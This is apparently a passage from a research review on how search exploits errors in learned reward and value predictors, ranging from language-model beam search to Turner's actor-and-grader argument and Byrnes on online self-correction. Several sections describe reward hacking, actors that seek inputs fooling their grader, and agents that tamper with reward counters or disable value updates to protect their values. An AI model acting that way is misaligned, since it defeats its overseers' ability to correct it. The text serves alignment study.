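Coverage still rose as search produced more solutions, but more slowly than with repeated sampling. Repeated sampling also has an advantage on this measure, because separate solutions are more varied than solutions that share their first steps. When the researchers instead kept the number of solutions at eight and raised the number of candidates the predictor chose from, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

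To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the language model finish each partial solution several times, and counted it as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches with an outcome value model, the search had at some point dropped every viable partial solution. When the search chose among partial solutions almost at random, it kept at least one viable one 11.2 percentage points more often on unfamiliar problems, but only 1.6 points more often on the school-level ones. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also attributes such search failures to imperfect value models.

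### When a wider search stops helping

The researchers who analysed tree search in Atari games have since applied the same reasoning to language models. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider one correct candidate among n, with a true quality that is Δ higher than the others'. The scores have random errors with a spread of σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from selection. This exceeds the correct candidate's advantage when n is larger than

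$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ and about 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the predictor allows a much wider search.

They tested beam widths from one to four on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width k, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so width four produces 16 candidates at each step. With a process reward model, accuracy was highest at width four for all three language models, with gains of 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points over no search. If accuracy eventually falls as the beam widens, it does so beyond the widths they tested.

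Accuracy fell for two of the three models when partial solutions were scored by the language model's own confidence in its text instead of by a trained predictor. It dropped from 59.7 to 54.3 percent for one and from 42.4 to 38.5 percent for the other, and stayed level for the third. The standard errors were as large as 3.4 points, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

Random errors of equal spread do not fully explain such a drop. However large the errors are, a correct candidate is still more likely than an average one to score highest, so choosing by score should do at least as well as choosing at random. The formula can seem to show otherwise because it compares the search with already having the correct candidate. If the drops are real, the errors probably favoured wrong solutions, either because the scores of wrong solutions varied more or because the scores rewarded something other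 than correctness. Dalal and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may favour steps that are fluent but wrong.

Two other trials give different answers about how much search is useful.

- Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 23 sets of problems. A search that kept only the best next step was right 71.6 percent of the time with 6 candidates per step and 71.2 percent with 20. Tree search and wider beams did no better than writing eight whole solutions and choosing one by its final score, although they cost more.
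- Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, gave ordinary beam search a budget of 16 or 64 parallel solutions. The larger budget raised accuracy in all eight combinations of language model and problem set, though in one case only from 87.4 to 87.5 percent.

The point at which more search stops helping varies, partly with how the predictor was trained. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), researchers kept four partial solutions and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. At 12, a predictor trained with their new method beat an outcome value model by 4.9 percent on both problem sets, while one trained on less reliable step labels did much worse and varied more with the number of continuations.

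### Early mistakes and overrated text

A search that drops all its viable partial solutions cannot recover. Joo and Klabjan prove that the chance of still having a viable one after many steps is at most the product of the chances of keeping one at each step. If a search has a 2 percent risk of dropping its last viable partial solution at each of 30 steps, it has a 55 percent chance of still having one at the end. Keeping several partial solutions lowers the risk, because several wrong ones must then outscore every viable one at the same step.

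The predictor also tends to be least reliable early in a solution, when a mistake does the most harm. Cinquin and colleagues measured how well its scores correlated with whether the final answer was right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was lower on kinds of problems missing from the predictor's training data.

Some failures come from the search method rather than the predictor. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which beam search fails even though the value function has no errors. The value function gives the average reward the language model would get by continuing normally. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The correct values are 0.5 and 0.1, so a narrow search drops the second opening, the only one that can lead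 to the best result. In the paper's example, beam search can fail on a 20-step problem even when it keeps 512 partial solutions.

No study seems to have established which features of a text these predictors overrate, though a recent one may exist. The best clue comes from Cinquin and colleagues, who found that search produced solutions with fewer steps and words than separate sampling did. The predictor may overrate short solutions, or the search may just finish them sooner. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by rewriting the same argument at different lengths and comparing the predictor's scores.

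There is indirect evidence that similar partial solutions share errors. Joo and Klabjan changed the search to maximize

$$\sum_i s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}}$$

over the partial solutions it keeps. Here sᵢ is the score of partial solution i, and Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of two of them, from 0 to 1. B sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose B is 1 and the search can keep two. Two near-copies that each score 0.9 have a total of 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. One of them together with an unrelated solution that scores 0.5 has a total of 1.4 − 1.41 = −0.01, so the search keeps the varied pair.

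On a set of 500 competition problems, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points over ordinary beam search without changing the predictor. The penalty protects against a predictor that overrates one group of similar solutions. It would help less against a predictor that prefers, say, short solutions, because those can differ widely in other ways. The trials used only small language models, and larger ones with better predictors may benefit from more search before it stops being useful.

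### Asking people about imagined behaviour

In the Atari experiments, people could correct a loophole only after an agent had exploited it. ReQueST, a method that Reddy and colleagues introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), looks for loopholes before the agent acts. It uses a learned dynamics model to generate imagined behaviour that would be informative for a person to judge. The person labels this behaviour with rewards, the reward predictor trains on the labels, and the process repeats.

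This method suits the reaching arm well. The dynamics model could simulate a fast spin, a person would give it a low reward, and the predictor would learn to predict a low reward for spinning before any real arm had spun. The most useful behaviour to ask a person about may be the plan with the highest predicted reward, because the planner would carry out that plan.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on handwritten digit recognition, two-dimensional navigation and car racing. It needed fewer questions than earlier methods, detected reward hacking before deployment, and produced predictors that worked well in new environments. They compared four ways of choosing what to ask about, and the best one depended on the task and how much data had already been collected.

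*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a larger test with real people, in which an agent collected objects in a three-dimensional world. The dynamics model was trained on 160 person-hours of careful exploration by people, and the reward predictor on another 10 person-hours of reward sketches, in which a person indicates how the reward changes over a clip. The agent became competent with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Almost no unsafe acts occurred apart from the human explorers' own mistakes.

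Counting unsafe acts does not show whether the predictor has learned a proxy. ReQueST can correct a proxy only if the imagined behaviour separates it from the real goal, and the dynamics model may have learned the same correlation as the predictor. In the apple game, a dynamics model trained on the original levels would predict apples behind every green door. People would keep rewarding the agent for going through those doors, and they would never judge a case where the room behind one was empty. Less realistic imagined scenes might include such a case. Reddy and colleagues adjusted the balance between realistic and informative questions and found that the best balance varied between tasks.

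### Ensembles of reward predictors

Another remedy is to train several reward predictors and combine them. Christiano and colleagues averaged three, and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than asking about random clips. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and they went back to a single predictor.

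Ensembles have been more useful for limiting how much a model exploits a predictor's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) optimized a language model for one reward predictor and found that its reward did not improve according to another predictor trained on the same data. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from errors that the two predictors did not share. Combining several predictors reduced this exploitation.

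Such predictors start as general language models and then receive further training on human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalized better when their members had different random seeds from the start than when they differed only in the later stage. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single predictors. However, some kinds of reward hacking were not prevented by any ensemble, because all the members of an ensemble made similar errors.

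*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the policy optimized for it converges to one optimized for the average predictor, which retains any bias that the members share.

In practice, errors may be partly shared. Suppose each of n predictors has an error with spread σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The spread of the average error is then

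$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, nine predictors reduce the spread to 75 percent of σ, compared with a third in the earlier example with independent errors. Adding more predictors cannot bring it below 71 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would help more, because it would reduce the spread for nine predictors to 54 percent.

Using an ensemble's lowest prediction instead of its average, as some robot planners do with their value functions, would also do little about a spinning arm that every member overrates. Correcting this error requires new data or different inputs, and Tien and colleagues' experiments suggest that even many comparisons of ordinary behaviour may not provide the necessary data.

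## Arguments about whether future planners would exploit or correct their predictors

Ensembles, cautious estimates and better data are meant to make a predictor harder for a search to exploit. Alex Turner argues in the online essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) that these defenses would fail in very capable agents, and that designers should avoid building agents that search for plans a predictor rates highly. Byrnes is more hopeful about many of the errors, because an agent that keeps learning can try an overrated plan and find out that it was bad. Both arguments concern agents far more capable than the planners tested so far.

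### An actor that looks for its grader's mistakes

Turner starts with a design in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* evaluates them. The designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many a plan will produce, and the designers train the actor to find plans with the highest grades. In a planner, the search serves as the actor and the predictor as the grader.

If this training works perfectly, the actor wants high grades, and it wants diamonds only as a way to get them. Given a plan that would produce a million diamonds, it would prefer one that produces none but contains something that makes the grader predict a billion. Turner concludes that an actor trained exactly as intended is searching for inputs that fool its grader. A better grader makes such inputs harder to find, but the actor keeps looking. Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that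 is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

This argument concerns what the finished agent is trying to do. It doesn't rule out rewarding an agent in training whenever it touches a diamond, since the agent need not end up wanting the reward. The argument also doesn't depend on tampering. A plan's grade could be whatever Albert Einstein would have thought of it after long reflection. An actor can't tamper with Einstein, but it can still look for a bad plan that he would have liked.

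The danger that a planner will exploit its predictor's errors grows with the range of possible plans. Turner expects little trouble from an agent that has only a few actions to choose from, but serious trouble if an action can be three paragraphs of English. Two hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰⁰ different texts. If a predictor's errors on them were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be about 60 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a hundred plans. No search could score all these texts, and the largest error among a thousand chosen at random would be only about 3.2 standard deviations. Turner is worried about an actor clever enough to find the misleading texts directly, much as the Go attackers learned to aim for rings.

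A grader that gives a point for one exact sequence of movements, and nothing for any other, has no errors for a planner to exploit. But people can design such a grader only if they already know the right plan. Turner limits the claim that planners can exploit graders to plans that people could not have specified themselves.

### An agent that values diamonds

Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds directly. The essay compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he benefits from finding ways to impress her without working. The other cares about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that he will daydream about it during mathematics, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He judges this plan by its consequences, but he does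 not search for the plan he would rate highest.

Turner therefore objects to agents that plan in order to get a high rating, not to planning or to choosing the best of a few options.

Turner thinks of values as many small learned influences on decisions, called *shards*, each active in certain situations. Values of this kind do not have to be perfect. A person who likes sweets has many habits of noticing, seeking and eating them, and would still like sweets after losing one. One person obsessed with diamonds may prefer pink stones and another white, but Turner expects both to make diamonds if they become superintelligent.

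The argument also depends on the agent being able to predict the results of its own thinking. Suppose an agent that values diamonds considers searching every plan it can imagine and choosing the one it rates highest. It can predict that the search would turn up plans that only look good, and that it would believe in one of them and end up with fewer diamonds. It therefore rejects the search and works on better ways of making diamonds. Turner concedes in a follow-up essay that such an agent would sometimes overrate a plan by accident, as people do. But an occasional small mistake does much less harm than the largest mistake such a search could find.

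The follow-up essay sketches such a planner in code. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes, and adopts a change if it predicts more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. This planner still selects plans by predicted score. After 200 rounds it would have scored 1,000 plans, though these would give it fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a large error, since each plan is a small change to an earlier one. In the apple game, a plan could gradually come to include more and more green doors, with every step looking like an improvement. To prevent this, the agent would have to foresee its own errors. The sketch labels one step as reflective but does not explain how the agent would detect those errors, and Turner says that the sketch leaves a lot out.

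### How would the agent get the right values?

Replying to Turner's essay, a commenter named Rohin agrees that the argument matters for any agent that rates many plans and carries out the best one, but asks why the alternative would be safer. Rohin argues that a capable agent's plans must be strongly selected for something, whether a grader's score or a value, and that the results can be bad if that something is slightly wrong.

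The mother in the example wants a child who values hard work, but she might instead get one who values difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. An agent meant to value diamonds could go wrong in the same way. If its trainers once mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewarded it, it may have learned to favour plans that produce pictures. If they rewarded it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz.

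Rohin's last example is goal misgeneralization. The plan with the quartz worked by the agent's own standards, so the agent would not be fooling itself. Reflection would not help, since the agent would check the plan against the value it had wrongly learned. Turner's alternative could therefore protect an agent from errors it would recognize, such as random noise or arbitrary scores for strange inputs, but it offers much less protection against a proxy the agent has come to value.

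Turner replies that Rohin holds the two designs to different standards, because he asks how designers would instil the right values but not how they would get the actor and grader right. Turner argues that if training succeeded in both cases, an agent that valued diamonds would make them, while an actor that aimed for high scores from a grader would still look for plans that the grader scores too highly, even if the grader itself valued diamonds. Rohin answers that the grader only has to be robust enough that this particular actor cannot exploit its errors.

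Another commenter distinguishes how a finished agent should think from how training could produce such an agent. Turner's essay is mostly about the first question. Rohin objects that designers must consider both questions to choose sensibly between the two designs, and this seems right. A way of thinking that avoids self-deception is valuable, but an agent could use it to pursue an unintended goal, such as green doors.

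### Can a planner avoid searching against its own values?

Rohin points out that even if a planner considers only two or three plans, something had to select them from all the possible ones, so considering few plans may not protect it from the worst errors. If the selected plans closely resemble ones that people have tried before, their results are fairly well known. Rohin thinks this could make agents meaningfully safer for a while, but people will eventually want plans that nobody has tried.

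In some situations planning may also be too useful to give up. An agent can copy suitable behaviour if any exists, or practise if it can safely make many attempts. If it can do neither, it has to imagine the results of its plans and judge them with a learned predictor, because it can't observe the real reward before it acts.

It is unclear whether Turner's criticism covers today's planners. Turner does not object to a person who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun. But TD-MPC2's search is designed only to achieve a higher predicted score, and in that respect it resembles the actor and grader. However, the search cannot work out where the predictor's errors are, because it has no understanding of the predictor, and its plans are very short.

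Careful thinkers can also harm themselves with their own ideas. In an example Turner quotes from a correspondent called tailcalled, the hard-working child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would cure his distraction, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner accepts that this could happen, but replies that the child was not trying to find a plan he would be fooled by. Turner also describes how one value might mislead another. A person's taste for luxury might lead him to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would stimulate the economy, which makes the plan appeal to his altruism. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to reconcile its values and stop doing this.

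Rohin gives a harder example, in which an agent that values diamonds runs so many factories that even a 0.001 percent gain in efficiency is worth a lot to it. It considers a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. The agent does not want to deceive itself, but in searching for efficiency it keeps reaching cases where its concept of a diamond is least certain. A planner could therefore find its predictor's errors while honestly pursuing the goal.

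### Tampering with an evaluator and being misled by it

An agent can benefit from tampering with an evaluator in the outside world in a way that it can't with an evaluator it uses in its own planning. Turner quotes Abram Demski's example of a box that calculates an agent's reward. An agent that tries to maximize the box's future output will rig the box if it can. An agent that instead uses the current box to evaluate possible futures has no reason to rig it, because the current box doesn't score a future more highly for having a higher reading on the box.

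In the apple game, one possible plan could be to rewrite the value function so that it gives every room 1,000 points. An agent that maximizes its future scores would adopt this plan. An agent that scores plans with its present value function would predict that this one yields no apples and give it zero. Scoring plans this way removes one reason to tamper with the value function, but the function would still use green doors as a proxy for apples and give 5 points to an empty room behind one.

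The planners described earlier mostly use this second design, since they apply their current predictors to imagined states. Turner argues that this design does not avoid the problem of the actor and grader. The child who wants to impress his mother also evaluates futures using his own model of her judgment, and he can find a plan that the model overrates without tampering with it.

### An agent that learns from its mistakes

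Turner's actor faces a grader whose errors persist until someone corrects them. By contrast, Byrnes describes an agent with a dynamics model, a planner, and a value function that training updates throughout the agent's life. Many of the experiments in earlier sections lacked this *online learning*. For example, Hallak and colleagues added search to a fixed value function, and the Go attackers trained against a fixed version of KataGo.

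Byrnes argues that misgeneralization in such an agent usually corrects itself. If the value function overrates a plan, the planner will choose it, the result will be worse than predicted, and training will lower the estimate. Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible acts and for states that the agent avoids exploring.

The apple game can illustrate all of this with a simple learning rule. After each visit to a doorway, training moves its estimated value V a fifth of the way toward the reward G that the agent found there:

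$$V \leftarrow V + 0.2\,(G - V)$$

The agent stands at the original fork, with one apple to the left and a green door to the right. It overrates going right, because it gives the doorway a value of 5 when the room behind it is empty in this level. As before, going right scores 4.5 and going left scores 1, so the agent goes right and finds nothing. Its estimate of the doorway's value falls to 4, then 3.2, and keeps falling with each visit. After six visits, going right still scores 1.18. After seven it scores 0.94, and the agent takes the apple on the left from then on, having missed seven apples.

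How widely this correction applies depends on what the network learns. If it learns that rooms behind green doors are empty in this level, the other green doors would stop attracting the agent too. But the agent would have to make seven more fruitless visits at the next green door if the network learns only that this one room is empty.

The agent can also underrate a plan. Suppose there is a blue door on the right, with apples worth 5 points behind it. The value function has learned to associate reward only with green doors, so it gives the blue door a value of 0, and the agent takes the single apple on the left every time. Since the agent never opens the blue door, it gets no experience that could raise the estimate, no matter how many times it reaches the fork.

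Some random exploration would help. If the agent goes right by chance at one fork in twenty, its first visit raises the estimate to 1, which gives going right a score of 0.9. The second visit raises the estimate to 1.8 and the score to 1.62, so the agent then chooses the blue door without relying on chance. The two visits take about 40 forks on average. A cautious planner that uses the lowest of ten estimates, as MRS.Q does, is less likely to pursue an overrated plan but more likely to leave an underrated one untested.

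Finally, suppose the plan is irreversible because the green door locks behind the agent, and the room is empty. Training lowers the estimate from 5 to 4 after the first visit, as before. But the agent needed seven visits to change its choice, and here it gets only one. Even if one visit corrected the estimate completely, the agent would never reach another fork where it could use the correction.

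### Why the exceptions could matter more in capable agents

Simple agents usually leave states unexplored by accident, but a capable one might do so deliberately. People often refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect it would make them want more. An agent that can predict how experience will change its values might similarly avoid experiences that would weaken them. This would protect both good and bad values. An agent that cares about apples might never try editing the score counter, and so never learn to value a high count for its own sake. But an agent that cares about green doors might avoid the rooms where it would learn that those doors have nothing behind them.

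Capable agents can also take more irreversible actions. The most serious for self-correction would be one that stops the learning, such as disabling updates to the value function. Byrnes expects some agents to interfere with their rewards to protect their existing values, so an agent might disable these updates while it still had the wrong goal.

Even when the updates continue, they bring the value function closer to the reward signal, which may differ from what the designers want. If the reward depends on a score counter, an agent that edits the counter receives a high reward, and the update then raises the estimated value of editing it. In such cases, online learning strengthens the behaviour that the designers wanted to prevent.

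A comment on *agi will have learnt utility functions*, another online essay, explains why an agent with a wrong goal may not behave erratically, which would make the problem harder to notice. An agent can make consistent decisions in pursuit of almost any goal, including a broken one. For example, an agent whose goal has collapsed into producing certain sensor readings, regardless of what is happening in the world, could pursue those readings as steadily as another agent pursues diamonds.

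### When the reward gives no answer

The overrated green door was easy to correct because the reward soon showed that the room was empty. In a truly new situation, the reward may give no evidence for or against a plan for a long time. During that time, the value function's estimates can agree with one another and all be wrong, as in the engine example.

Suppose the agent enters a long, unfamiliar corridor with no rewards along the way. The value function gives the entrance 5 points, the next step 5 ÷ 0.9 = 5.6, the one after that 6.2, and so on up to 14.3 at the tenth step. Each estimate exactly matches its training target, so the agent can walk all ten steps without correction. It finds out whether there is a reward only when it reaches the end. An agent carrying out a plan for a new business or a new drug could go years without correction in the same way.

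If people provide the reward, they may also be unable to judge a result unlike any they have seen. Designers could use a learned reward predictor instead, but its score would be another extrapolation from the same kind of data. If the reward predictor has learned the same proxy as the value function, updating the value function on its scores will reinforce the error. The feeding robot's predictor would have kept giving a high score to a spoon behind the person's head as long as nobody added a new comparison.

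Byrnes's optimism about self-correction is compatible with the earlier warning that the value function and the true reward diverge on novel plans, because they diverge before the agent tries the plan and self-correction can begin only afterwards. Self-correction therefore helps most with errors that do little harm, show up quickly and are likely to recur. A planner that carries out a large, novel plan once benefits little from it.

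### Plan generators that learn to please the value function

A policy or other generator that proposes mostly sensible candidate plans can keep a planner's search away from the value function's worst errors. MuZero's policy prior seems to do this in Cart Pole.

The same face classifier can give good or bad results depending on how a program generates the images it scores. If the program draws a few images from a collection of ordinary photographs and keeps the one with the highest score, that image will probably show a face. If it can instead draw high-scoring images directly from the space of all possible images, it may produce meaningless patterns that the classifier mislabels as faces.

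The worry is that training can turn a generator of the first kind into the second. Designers want the generator to propose good plans, so they may train it to propose plans that the value function scores highly. Let p(a) be the probability that the generator proposes plan a, and J(a) the plan's predicted score. One simple form of this training changes the probability to

$$p'(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta J(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\beta J(b)}}$$

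where β determines how large the change is. In the earlier example, one plan in 200 led to an empty room behind a green door. The predictor scored it at about 14, although it was really worth 3. Suppose the other plans are all worth 8 and get a score of 8, and β is 0.5. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of proposing a green-door plan by e³, or about 20.

| Rounds of training | Share of green-door plans | Chance of at least one among ten proposals |
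|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 62% |
| 2 | 67% | almost 100% |

After two rounds, limiting the planner to ten proposals offers practically no protection, because the generator has already done the searching.

The result is different if the generator learns from its plans' real rewards. Green-door plans are worth 5 points less than the others, so the first round reduces their share from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,400. A generator that repeats the kinds of plans that have worked doesn't necessarily propose every plan that would get a high score from the predictor. It has to encounter an overrated plan first, and if it learns from real rewards, trying that plan will make it less likely to propose similar ones.

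Training on the search's own choices falls between the two. AlphaZero trains its policy prior to match the moves its search selects. If the value network overrates a kind of position, the search may select moves that lead there more often, and the prior will learn to assign those moves higher probability. AlphaZero also trains its value network on the results of finished games, which can correct the error. A planner that trained its generator mostly on imagined plans would have no such check.

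A planner could also receive a limited task, such as finding the shortest route to a particular room, instead of an instruction to maximize the value function. Its search would then not favor states that the value function overrates. But this moves the problem to the choice of task. If the value function is used to choose the task and has learned a proxy, the planner can still take the shortest route to a green door.

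### Screening new experience

An agent that learns for its whole life can also learn from bad data. A broken sensor may report rewards that never occurred, or a person may deliberately feed the agent false ones. Designers may therefore want to screen each new experience before the agent learns from it. The agent's current predictor is a convenient screen, but it can block the corrections that Byrnes's argument depends on.

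Suppose the agent discards any experience in which the reward differs from the prediction by more than 3 points. It predicts 5 points behind the green door and finds none, so it discards the experience and the estimate stays at 5. It keeps returning to the green door indefinitely, whereas without this rule seven visits would have corrected the error. If the original estimate had been 2.5, the agent would have kept the experience and training would have lowered the estimate. The rule therefore prevents the agent from correcting its largest errors.

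Screening by predicted value can also fail when an agent uses it to choose its most promising experiences as examples for its policy to imitate. The agent would keep visits to empty green rooms and discard visits to full blue ones. Choosing the examples by observed reward would avoid this, provided that the reward is reliable.

Designers could instead have the agent learn most from its biggest surprises. This would correct the error about the green door faster, but it would also give a broken sensor more influence. A compromise is to set surprising experiences aside and use them once several independent observations agree. For example, the agent might learn that green rooms are empty after three visits with different sensors. A second predictor trained on the same games would be a weaker safeguard, because it would probably rate empty green rooms as just as unlikely.

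Screening experiences with the current predictor can therefore prevent self-correction if the agent discards the evidence that contradicts the predictor. Engineers could check for this by saving the discarded experiences and looking for features they share. Random sensor faults should be scattered across many kinds of situations, so if most of the discarded experiences came from behind green doors, the predictor would be the more likely source of the error.
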